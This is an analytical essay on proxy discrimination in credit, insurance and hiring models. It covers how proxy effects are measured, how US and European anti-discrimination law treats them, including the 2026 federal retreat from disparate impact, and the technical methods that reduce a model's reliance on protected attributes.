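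Prince and Schwarcz reach the opposite conclusion because they think the relevant laws have other aims, such as spreading the cost of illness among insurance customers. An obscure combination of purchases defeats a ban on genetic data if it restores the prices the ban was meant to prevent. Hellman's framework can accommodate this disagreement, because the wrong of using a protected attribute carries over to another variable when the reason for protecting the attribute also applies to that variable, and demeaning treatment is only one possible reason. Her third premise therefore seems more secure than her conclusions about particular cases.

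### Measuring the strength of a proxy

Two papers from 2026 try to measure proxies, and they measure different things. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, ask how much of an insurance price comes from what a customer's data reveal about a protected attribute. They start from the equation for an accurate blind model and enter the customer's data twice:

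ν(x, x′) = Σₐ E[Y|X=x, a] × P(a|X=x′)

Here x determines the expected cost for each group, and x′ determines only the probability of belonging to each group. Changing only x gives the direct effect, and changing only x′ gives the proxy effect. In the mileage example, moving from low to high mileage has a direct effect of 200 euros. The proxy effect is 20 euros, because the probability of being a man rises by 0.4 and men cost 50 euros more. For inputs such as age, the method uses rates of change. For categories, it uses numerical coordinates and splits the whole price change exactly between the two effects.

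The researchers tested the method on two insurance datasets with gender as the protected attribute. In the first, which held about 100,000 car insurance records, women's expected claims were about 33 per cent lower than those of otherwise similar men. But age was a weak predictor of a customer's gender, so its proxy effect was far smaller than its direct effect. When the researchers artificially strengthened the link between age and gender about tenfold, the proxy effect grew by about the same factor, though the direct effect still dominated.

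The second dataset covered 172,559 customers of a European insurer. The researchers took 1,000 of these customers and changed one characteristic at a time. The median direct effect was 9.6 per cent of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24 per cent. One influential category itself predicted fewer claims but was more common among women, who had slightly higher expected claims, so its proxy effect partly offset its direct effect.

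Abootalebi and colleagues warn against generalising from these small effects and cite other research that found strong proxy effects for ethnicity in car insurance. Their paper is a submitted manuscript and contains no statement of interests.

Sharma measures proxy capacity, meaning how far an input can reveal a group, whether or not a model uses it that way. The test divides an input into ranges or categories and finds the one with the highest share of group members. It flags the input if that share reaches a threshold T:

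T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

π is the group's share of all the records, and B is the strength of evidence required. If B is 19, a value must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members. The threshold is then 95 per cent for a group that makes up half the records, but about 37 per cent for a group that makes up 3 per cent. A fixed threshold of 95 per cent would require far stronger evidence for the smaller group.

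The test finds specific values or narrow ranges of an input that indicate group membership but that average measures overlook. In one artificial dataset, members of a group were concentrated in a narrow range of an input, where they made up 91 per cent of the records, yet the correlation across all records was only 0.02. In US census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that indicated the category "Asian-Pacific Islander". A standard average measure ranked "United States" above all three countries.

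The result depends heavily on B. In Californian data, people recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7 per cent of the records but about 29 per cent of those without a high-school diploma. Sharma set B at 3, which put the threshold at 28 per cent, so the test flagged education. With B at 19, the threshold would have been about 72 per cent and education would have passed. Sharma also trained software to adjust a flagged input so that it reveals less about the group. In three of the versions tested on the Californian data, the adjusted input kept 51 to 89 per cent of the accuracy that education had added.

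Sharma suggests that lenders choose B partly by looking at inputs they already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. A lender could therefore set B so high that every input it already uses would pass. Upstart, which employs Sharma, funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them. The test also checks one input at a time, so inputs that reveal a group only in combination can all pass.

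In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes comparing models instead of testing each against a fixed limit. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one with the weaker "total proxy power". The choice is harder when the more accurate model also relies more on proxies, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers develop caps for such cases over time.

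### A poor stand-in for the outcome

"Proxy" can also mean a variable that stands in for the outcome being predicted, rather than for a protected attribute. For example, a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend may train its model on past reconvictions, because nobody has a record of undetected crimes. Tschantz sets such cases aside because they raise the separate problem that the model may be learning to predict the wrong thing.

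The best-known example comes from US healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines commercial software that helped a large hospital choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Race was not an input. The paper compares the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records.

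Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for the top 3 per cent of scores, where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, and the software treated this lower spending as a sign of better health.

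The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the same kinds of input to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer and found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the original bias by 84 per cent.

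An auditor who searched only the software's inputs for proxies for race could have missed this fault, because correcting it meant changing the outcome the model predicted. The firefighters' strength test can have a similar fault. If it measures how much applicants can bench-press, it may be a poor stand-in for the ability to drag someone out of a burning building, and could exclude women who would do the job well, even if the fire service never intended that and the test partly predicts performance.

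## When does the law treat the use of a proxy as discrimination?

Someone who loses a loan or a job because of a proxy can usually challenge the decision in one of two ways. In the United States, she can claim disparate treatment by proving that somebody chose the criterion in order to sort people by a protected attribute. Or she can claim disparate impact by proving that the criterion harms her group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the motive. Disparate impact matters more for models, because software that finds a proxy by itself has no motive, but US federal agencies have been trying to end such claims since 2025. European law has two similar categories but doesn't require a motive for either, so a company may have no defence for using certain proxies.

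### Choosing a stand-in on purpose

The law treats a neutral criterion as race when someone has chosen it as a stand-in for race. Oklahoma once required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, along with their descendants. The rule did not mention race, but few Black Americans could vote on that date, so the exemption mainly covered white people. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Guinn v. United States* (1915).

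Whether an employer discriminates by using a proxy for age can depend on why it uses it. In 1986 the manufacturer Hazen Paper fired Walter Biggins, aged 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service needed for a pension. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that firing someone to save pension costs is not in itself age discrimination, because a young worker can have ten years of service and an older one may have just been hired. It left open whether an employer would be discriminating if it used the same pension data to target workers because it assumed they were old.

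Companies rarely write down that they intend to discriminate. Since *Arlington Heights* (1977), courts have inferred intent from circumstances such as the size of the unequal effect, the history of the decision and any departure from normal procedure. Foreseeing the effect does not by itself prove intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for public jobs, even though more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to keep women out.

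A lender that adds postcodes to its model to avoid Black borrowers is therefore liable, but one whose software gives weight to postcodes without anyone asking for it probably is not. A harder case is a lender that keeps using shopping records after an audit shows that they predict default almost entirely because they reveal the customer's sex. The Massachusetts case suggests that knowledge alone does not make the lender liable, while the pension case suggests that relying on the link with sex might. A customer would need the audit report to raise the question.

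### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had a significant connection with doing the jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court made these "disparate impact" claims harder to win. Congress reversed part of that decision in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

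A claim now has three steps, which the fire service's strength test can illustrate.

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. If 90 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women pass a bench-press test, this is easy. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a pass rate below four fifths of the best group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and here the women's rate is one sixth of the men's.
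2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The fire service might produce a study showing that people who lift more also perform better at fires.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose 80 men and 40 women can drag a weighted dummy across a yard, and this test predicts performance equally well at a similar cost. The fire service would have to switch.

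Opaque models make the first step harder, because the claimant must normally isolate the practice that caused the harm. But Title VII allows her to treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated. The second step favours the company. Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that a model which accurately predicts something relevant to the job will usually count as justified, even if it has learned from past exclusion. Prince and Schwarcz made a similar point about proxies, which companies use because they are predictive. Much therefore depends on the third step, and on whether anyone has looked for another equally accurate model.

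The Justice Department wants all three steps to be harder for claimants. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that the usual reading of the law pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and then lost in the Supreme Court to firefighters who had passed. To avoid this, the Office of Legal Counsel would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and an employer would need only a rational business purpose. The claimant would have to prove the exact cause of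 the disparity and produce an equally effective alternative.

On this reading, the bench-press test would pass the second step without a study, and so would nearly any input that improves a model's predictions. The reading fits the statute badly, because Title VII makes an employer liable if it fails to justify the practice or if it refuses a suitable alternative, so a claimant who wins at the second step should not need the third. *Griggs* also fits poorly with a theory based on intent. The opinion answers that Duke Power's intent was at least suspect, since the company introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect.

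The opinion does not bind courts or private claimants. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still be liable under Title VII, and another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, says the opinion does not end the disparate impact doctrine. But the EEOC had already stopped investigating disparate impact complaints, so workers now have to bring such cases themselves.

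### The CFPB's 2026 rule on credit

From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that approved far more men than women could be liable without any intent to discriminate, unless its model met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity. The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026, in effect since 21 July, replaced this with a statement that the act does not provide for the effects test.

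The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a Fair Housing Act case, the Supreme Court said that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the actor's state of mind, and when covering it fits the law's purpose. The wording of four provisions shows why the credit act's coverage of disparate impact is disputed.

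| Provision | Key words | Supreme Court on effects claims |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, employment | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Allowed |
| Fair Housing Act, sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" | Allowed |
| Fair Housing Act, home loans | "discriminate against any person in making available such a transaction" | Allowed |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "discriminate against any applicant" | Not decided |

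The first two provisions refer to what happens to people. The credit act only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other grounds, which the CFPB reads as a ban on disparate treatment alone. The home-loan provision complicates this reading because it has no clear language about effects either. The CFPB replies that the home-loan provision is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only disparate treatment were unlawful. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a sound scoring system.

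Opponents also rely on the text. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the credit act. Others told the CFPB that the act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that a lender can violate it unintentionally. The CFPB answered that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to purpose.

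The legislative history supports the opponents more clearly. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives both facts little weight. It considers the statute's wording more important than the report, and regards Congress's failure to change the act as weak evidence that Congress approved of the courts' reading. Commenters who supported the rule added that Congress votes on statutes, not committee reports, and that this report came two years after the original ban. Past court decisions give the opponents less support than fifty years of practice might suggest. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact, without analysing its text,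 and two others have assumed so without deciding.

The home-loan provision seems to give the opponents their best textual argument, because the Supreme Court has already interpreted very similar wording as they do. But the Court gave few reasons, and it called the effects language elsewhere in the housing act "of central importance". According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the present conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

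The CFPB also argues that lenders worried about disparities might adjust their policies by race or sex, or avoid new methods that could widen access to credit. Opponents replied that the CFPB had no example of lenders adjusting their policies in this way, and that approving one applicant need not mean refusing another, because loans, unlike university places, are not limited in number.

The new commentary keeps liability for the intentional use of proxies, which covers redlining but not most proxies that a model learns. Commenters pointed out that intent is especially hard to prove with automated credit models. The CFPB noted that disparate impact rules may burden AI developers, and added that any gap in protection was Congress's choice. It left the courts to decide whether a statistical disparity alone could prove disparate treatment.

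Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. The Alliance says that the rule increases the risk from lenders' algorithms. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers, represented by NCLC and other organisations, filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

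Customers can still argue in their own cases that the act covers disparate impact, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But they may win little over current lending, because the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

### Which federal statutes still allow effects claims?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the credit act against car dealers and other non-bank lenders. In August 2026, the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* ended the agency's use of disparate impact claims "in any context". The FTC will also stop bringing a newer kind of case, which treated discrimination as an unfair business practice under its general consumer protection powers. It will still pursue intentional discrimination,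 including cases where a neutral policy serves as a pretext for it.

The FTC argues that almost every policy affects some group more than another, so officials can choose whom to accuse. The second and third steps of the test are meant to prevent this by allowing practices that have a good reason and no better alternative. The agency answers that this defence offers little protection in practice because cautious companies act as if it did not exist. That may be true of some employers, but it is at least as good a reason to clarify the defence as to abolish claims based on unequal effects.

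Neither the FTC nor the CFPB can repeal a statute, and several statutes still allow people to sue over effects:

- Title VII allows such claims in employment by its own text.
- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows them too, but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, as opposed to employees, cannot bring them.
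- The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly forbids employers and businesses open to the public to use standards that have the effect of discriminating by disability.
- The Fair Housing Act allows them for housing and home loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on the subject, but NCLC notes that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still stands.

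The statute on genetic information in employment expressly excludes disparate impact claims, and the law on federally funded programmes does not let individuals bring them. Whether the credit act allows such claims is disputed, so a borrower who is refused a car loan may have to rely on state law. A borrower who is refused a mortgage can still use the three-step test under federal law.

### State laws that still cover effects

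Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of these laws cover discriminatory effects. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact claims remain lawful and enforceable, and that the President and federal agencies cannot rewrite acts of Congress.

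Massachusetts had already applied its law to a scoring model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations about its automated underwriting. The model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, so an applicant with good finances could lose points because of other students' defaults. The state said this had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under the new Regulation B, that input would be lawful unless someone had chosen it to disadvantage those groups.

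New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, covering lending, housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is the Justice Department's argument applied to a state's rules. It is strongest if a lender can reduce a disparity only by treating applicants differently by race, and weaker if the lender can stop using a poor input for all applicants.

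Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion and certain other decisions. It separately forbids them to use postcodes "as a proxy for protected classes". This second ban could cover only employers that use postcodes to sort people by race, or it could cover any model in which postcodes are predictive partly because they correlate with race. An employer that uses postcodes to estimate commuting times would be safe under the first reading but might not be under the second.

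California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. This is the broad statistical definition, which would include the fire service's strength test. But the rules don't ban every proxy, and an employer can still defend a practice with an unequal effect by showing that the job requires it.

### Two lawsuits against models

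Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. It also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening to its software.

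In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim if Workday's recommendation tools had assessed them since September 2020. It did so because their claims share the question of whether the tools have a disparate impact on older applicants, but it did not decide that question. Workday can ask the court to reverse the approval after both sides have exchanged evidence.

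In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, alleges that the insurer's fraud-detection software uses data that act as proxies for race, so that Black customers face more paperwork and longer delays when they make a home insurance claim. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 homeowners because they had not seen the software. In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to continue.

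In both cases the claimants got past the first stage without identifying any faulty input, because a court at that stage decides only whether the allegations are plausible. To win, they must prove that the software caused the disparity, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The Justice Department's proposed standard, which requires specific facts about causation from the start, might have ended either case before the claimants could ask for that evidence.

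### Direct discrimination without a motive

In EU and UK law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. A company generally cannot justify this, apart from exceptions such as genuine job requirements and certain differences by age. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. As in the United States, a company can justify such a criterion. In the EU and UK, the criterion must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

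Direct discrimination requires no bad motive, which is the main contrast with US law. In the 1980s the English town of Eastleigh let people of pension age swim free. The state pension began at 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming, both aged 61, only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but in 1990 the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the pension age depended on sex. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

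Weerts and colleagues argue that some models do the same thing. They set two conditions. An input, or a combination of inputs, must be inextricably linked to the protected attribute (proxy capacity), and the model must treat people worse on the basis of that link (proxy use). A hiring model that marks down graduates of a women's college would plausibly meet both. Everyone who loses points for this reason is a woman, as in the pregnancy case, and it makes no difference whether the employer knew what the model had learned. If it does meet both, the employer could not defend the model by showing that it predicts well.

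Postcodes are harder to fit into this argument, and the Court of Justice's case law is mixed. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company that suspected tampering had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The Court said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, even though the woman who complained was not Roma herself. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because his birthplace was outside the EU and its close partners. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, since a country of birth does not determine a person's ethnicity.

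British courts have also required a very close link between a proxy and the protected attribute. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that a bakery had not directly discriminated by sexual orientation when it refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The court reasoned that people of every orientation support gay marriage. By that standard, 300 purchases that together identify women with 95 per cent accuracy might not be a close enough proxy for sex, since some of the people affected would be men.

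This leaves Weerts and colleagues' argument with the problem of how strong a link must be. Courts developed the idea of an inextricable link for criteria such as pregnancy, which are tied to a protected attribute by logic or biology. A model's inputs are linked to sex or ethnicity statistically, so any threshold, whether 95 or 99 per cent, would be somewhat arbitrary. A company could justify a model just below the threshold but not one just above it. A court might set the threshold so high that almost no model reached it. A strict ban might also catch harmless uses, such as a tiny weight on a revealing input that changes hardly any decisions. The second condition, proxy use, helps with this only if a court can measure how much the input affected the result.

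The argument is still persuasive for obvious cases, such as the women's college. If a manager would be discriminating directly by rejecting those graduates, it is hard to see why the same rule should become justifiable when software applies it.

Most other proxies will fall under indirect discrimination, where European claimants have some advantages over American ones. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. It held that the claimants had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage, not why it did so. This helps claimants challenge models whose workings are obscure. The Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), where women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody outside the company could understand. It required the employer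 to prove that the system did not discriminate. A company in Europe must also show that its criterion is necessary, so it is largely responsible for looking for a less harmful alternative, whereas in the United States the claimant must find one.

### Should the law limit proxy power itself?

The law could limit how much a model relies on information about protected attributes, rather than testing for motives or results. Suppose a lender has built four models, and an auditor has scored each one's "proxy power" from 0 to 100. A higher AUC means better predictions of default, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

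| Model | AUC | Proxy power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 12 |
| B | 0.78 | 5 |
| C | 0.75 | 2 |
| D | 0.62 | 0 |

A ban on all proxies would leave only model D, which predicts not much better than chance. Nearly every input correlates with some protected attribute, so a literal ban would make most scoring unlawful, and courts would probably avoid that by narrowing the meaning of "proxy". A ban can work if it names a specific input, as in Illinois, but other inputs may still give the model the same information.

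Fagan's proposal to require the weakest proxy power among comparable models would select B, because A relies more on proxies without predicting any better. This test resembles the third step of a disparate impact claim. The result depends on which models count as comparable. The lender must use C if a loss of 0.03 in AUC is acceptable; otherwise B is enough. A lender could also keep using A by never building B, so the rule works only if lenders have a duty to search for alternatives or claimants can afford to search for them.

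A fixed cap would apply regardless of what other models existed. With a cap of 3, the lender could use C or D, and with a cap of 10 it could also use B. Companies would know the limit in advance, and an inspector could check it without building rival models. But a cap gives a lender no reason to improve once it is below the limit, and the same cap could be easy to meet in one city and impossible in a more segregated one. The result also depends on how the auditor measures proxy power. Sharma's test flags education as a proxy at one setting but not at another.

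The comparison between models looks the most practical of the three, although it may face the same constitutional challenge as disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A lender that replaces model A with model B could answer that it is making race matter less to the score, regardless of the effect on the racial balance.

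Limits on proxy power do not require equal results. In the earlier example of two postcodes, the model that used savings had no proxy power but produced a larger gap between the groups than the model that used only postcode. A limit on proxy power would favour the savings model, but under a disparate impact test the lender would still have to justify the larger gap.

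## Can a model be made to ignore proxies, and at what cost?

Several methods can stop a model from using an input as a proxy for a protected attribute. Most of them need data on that attribute, and most lose some accuracy. In the version of the postcode example with a factory closure, the blind model's scores for the two postcodes differed by 8 points, of which 2 came from the closure and 6 from the missing group column. A good method would make the model ignore the proxy, which would reduce the difference to the 2 points that came from the closure.

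### Dropping the strongest proxies

The simplest method is to delete any input that reveals too much about the protected attribute. A lender needs that attribute to find those inputs, but not to train or use the final model. In the example, deleting postcode gives everyone the average score of 16 per cent, so the lender loses the 2 useful points along with the other 6.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. US lenders typically check whether each input has a sensible connection with creditworthiness and how strongly it correlates with a protected attribute, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. If the finished model still produces a large disparity, most use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input at a time, retrain the model and measure the change. A former regulator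 said this "tends to be as far as companies go".

Drop-one analysis is of little use when the information is spread across many inputs. In the earlier example, 11 weak clues together identified a person's group 88 per cent of the time, and removing any one of them lowered the figure only to 86 per cent. Several interviewees considered the method outdated for complex models.

### Changing the inputs

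A lender can also keep an input but remove the part that the protected attribute predicts. Suppose postcode 1 is coded as 1 and postcode 2 as 0, and the average is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The lender subtracts the group's average from each person's value, so a resident of postcode 1 gets 0.2 if she belongs to A and 0.8 if she belongs to B. The new column does not correlate with group, and a linear model trained on it recovers the 2-point effect of the closure.

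With this method, the lender needs the attribute to use the model as well as to train it, because it has to know which average to subtract. The method also gives neighbours different scores. In postcode 1, a member of A scores 16.4 and a member of B scores 17.6. A flexible model could also infer the group from the new column, because only members of A have the value 0.2.

Sharma's software for adjusting inputs needs the protected attribute only during training. It corrects a suspect input using the applicant's other inputs, balancing how much the corrected value still reveals about the attribute against how far it departs from the original. Similarly, a lender might cap the length of credit history at a few years, so that it reveals less about age but a very short history still counts.

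Learned representations apply the same idea to all inputs at once. One program turns an applicant's data into a new set of numbers, and a second is trained to predict her group from them. The first is trained to produce numbers that predict repayment but make the second program's predictions inaccurate. The lender needs the attribute for this training but not for new applicants. An engineer told Black and colleagues that one such adversarial method was "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis".

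If the method succeeds completely, the new numbers have the same distribution in both groups, and so does any score based on them. That equalises average scores but also hides real differences. In the earlier example, where savings explained the whole gap in default rates, the new numbers could not accurately record who had savings. Success is also hard to verify, because a better guessing program might still work out which group a person belongs to.

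### Averaging the attribute out

A different approach gives the model the protected attribute in training and then neutralises it in use. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the contentious inputs. Mathias Lindholm and colleagues developed the idea for insurers in 2022 as the "discrimination-free price". It takes three steps:

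1. The lender trains an aware model on past borrowers, with group as one of the inputs. The model can then separate the effect of the closure from that of group membership.
2. For each new applicant, it calculates one score as if she belonged to A and another as if she belonged to B, leaving her other inputs unchanged.
3. It averages the two scores, using the same weights for every applicant. The usual weights are the groups' shares of the whole population.

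As a formula:

h(X) = Σₐ E[Y|X,a] × P(a)

Here P(a) replaces the P(a|X) of an accurate blind model, so an applicant's address no longer affects the weight given to each group. In the original example, which has no closure, the two groups are equally large and both postcodes score 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. With the closure, postcode 1 scores 17 per cent and postcode 2 scores 15, which keeps the 2-point difference the lender wanted. New applicants do not have to disclose their group.

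The method also removes the influence of inputs that are predictive only because they correlate with the attribute. Fagan imagines a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Once the model includes marital status, both inputs lose all their predictive power, so averaging marital status out gives every applicant the same score. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require models of this general kind, which isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables".

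The table compares how the methods perform in the example with the closure. Predictive gain is how much a method reduces squared error compared with predicting 16 per cent for everyone, as a share of the aware model's reduction.

| Model | Postcode 1, A / B | Postcode 2, A / B | Gap between group averages | Predictive gain | Needs a new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 22 / 12 | 20 / 10 | 11.2 | 100% | Yes |
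| Blind | 20 / 20 | 12 / 12 | 4.8 | 50% | No |
| Group averaged out | 17 / 17 | 15 / 15 | 1.2 | 22% | No |
| Group average subtracted from postcode | 16.4 / 17.6 | 14.4 / 15.6 | 0 | 2% | Yes |
| Postcode dropped | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 0 | 0% | No |

Averaging leaves a gap of 1.2 points because living near the closed factory raises anyone's risk, and more members of A live there. The remaining gap can be much larger, as in the savings example, where it stays at 10 points because group adds nothing to the aware model's predictions and averaging therefore doesn't change them. Removing proxy effects and equalising group averages are separate aims, and Abootalebi and colleagues cite proofs by Lindholm's group that the two can be incompatible.

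How much accuracy is lost depends on how much of the blind model's accuracy came from inferring the group. In the example with the closure, averaging cuts the predictive gain by more than half but still does better than dropping postcode. In the original example, averaging removes the entire gain, because postcode had no effect of its own. In the insurance data where Abootalebi and colleagues found only weak proxy effects for gender, the loss should be small.

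Averaging may change prices without changing approvals. Postcode 1 still scores higher than postcode 2, so a lender that refuses everyone above 16 per cent will refuse the same people as before.

The choice of weights also affects the predicted total. Suppose the closure harmed only members of A, 30 per cent of whom now default in postcode 1. The lender should expect 380 defaults among its 2,000 borrowers, but the averaged scores predict only 350. An insurer that underestimated claims in this way would charge too little to cover them. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) accepts that other weights may be justified, for example to make prices unbiased. Here, weights of 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B would raise the predicted total to 380.

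Averaging sex out of a model can require predictions for combinations of inputs that never occur. If a hiring model uses attendance at a women's college, the employer needs a prediction for male graduates of that college. The model has to extrapolate, and the employer has no records to check the prediction against.

The lender also needs the attribute for its past borrowers, and it may not have that data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method for insurers that hold the attribute only in a privacy-protected form.

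### Can knowing the group make a score fairer?

Averaging assumes that the protected attribute should have no influence on the score. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue instead that the prediction should be as accurate as possible and that a preference for fairness should change how people use it, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. They tested this on nationally representative data about US college students. According to the extract in Phenomenal World's *Visible Constraint*, including race improved the predicted grades of the students a college would admit and could also raise the share of them who were Black.

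Both can improve because the same input may mean different things in different groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, and 800 in group A and 200 in group B have short credit files. In group A, a short file usually means that no bank served the neighbourhood, and 10 per cent of these borrowers default. In group B, it usually means inexperience with money, and 20 per cent default. In both groups, borrowers with long files have an 8 per cent risk of default.

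| Model | Average score, group A | Average score, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Blind | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Group averaged out | 13.6 | 9.4 |

Group A is slightly safer, but the blind model makes it look riskier. Averaging makes this worse because it treats every short file as equally likely to belong to either group. Averaging is therefore a good remedy when an input helps a model guess someone's group, but a bad one when the input misrepresents one group's risk.

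In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis (2022) argues that lenders cannot make an algorithm non-discriminatory by excluding inputs. She identifies two problems that remain after a lender deletes race. Some inputs accurately record the results of unfair treatment, such as the income of a woman whose employer underpays her. Others are inaccurate. She cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which 21 per cent of consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports. These errors are especially worrying if they are more common among racial minorities.

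Gillis also objects to fixed lists of approved inputs, because they can entrench the exclusion of people with little conventional credit history. About 7.1 million US households had no bank account in 2019, and Black and Latino households were more than twice as likely as average to lack one. She points to research in which cash-flow records predicted default in different demographic groups, so a rule that allowed only traditional data could deny credit to some people who would repay.

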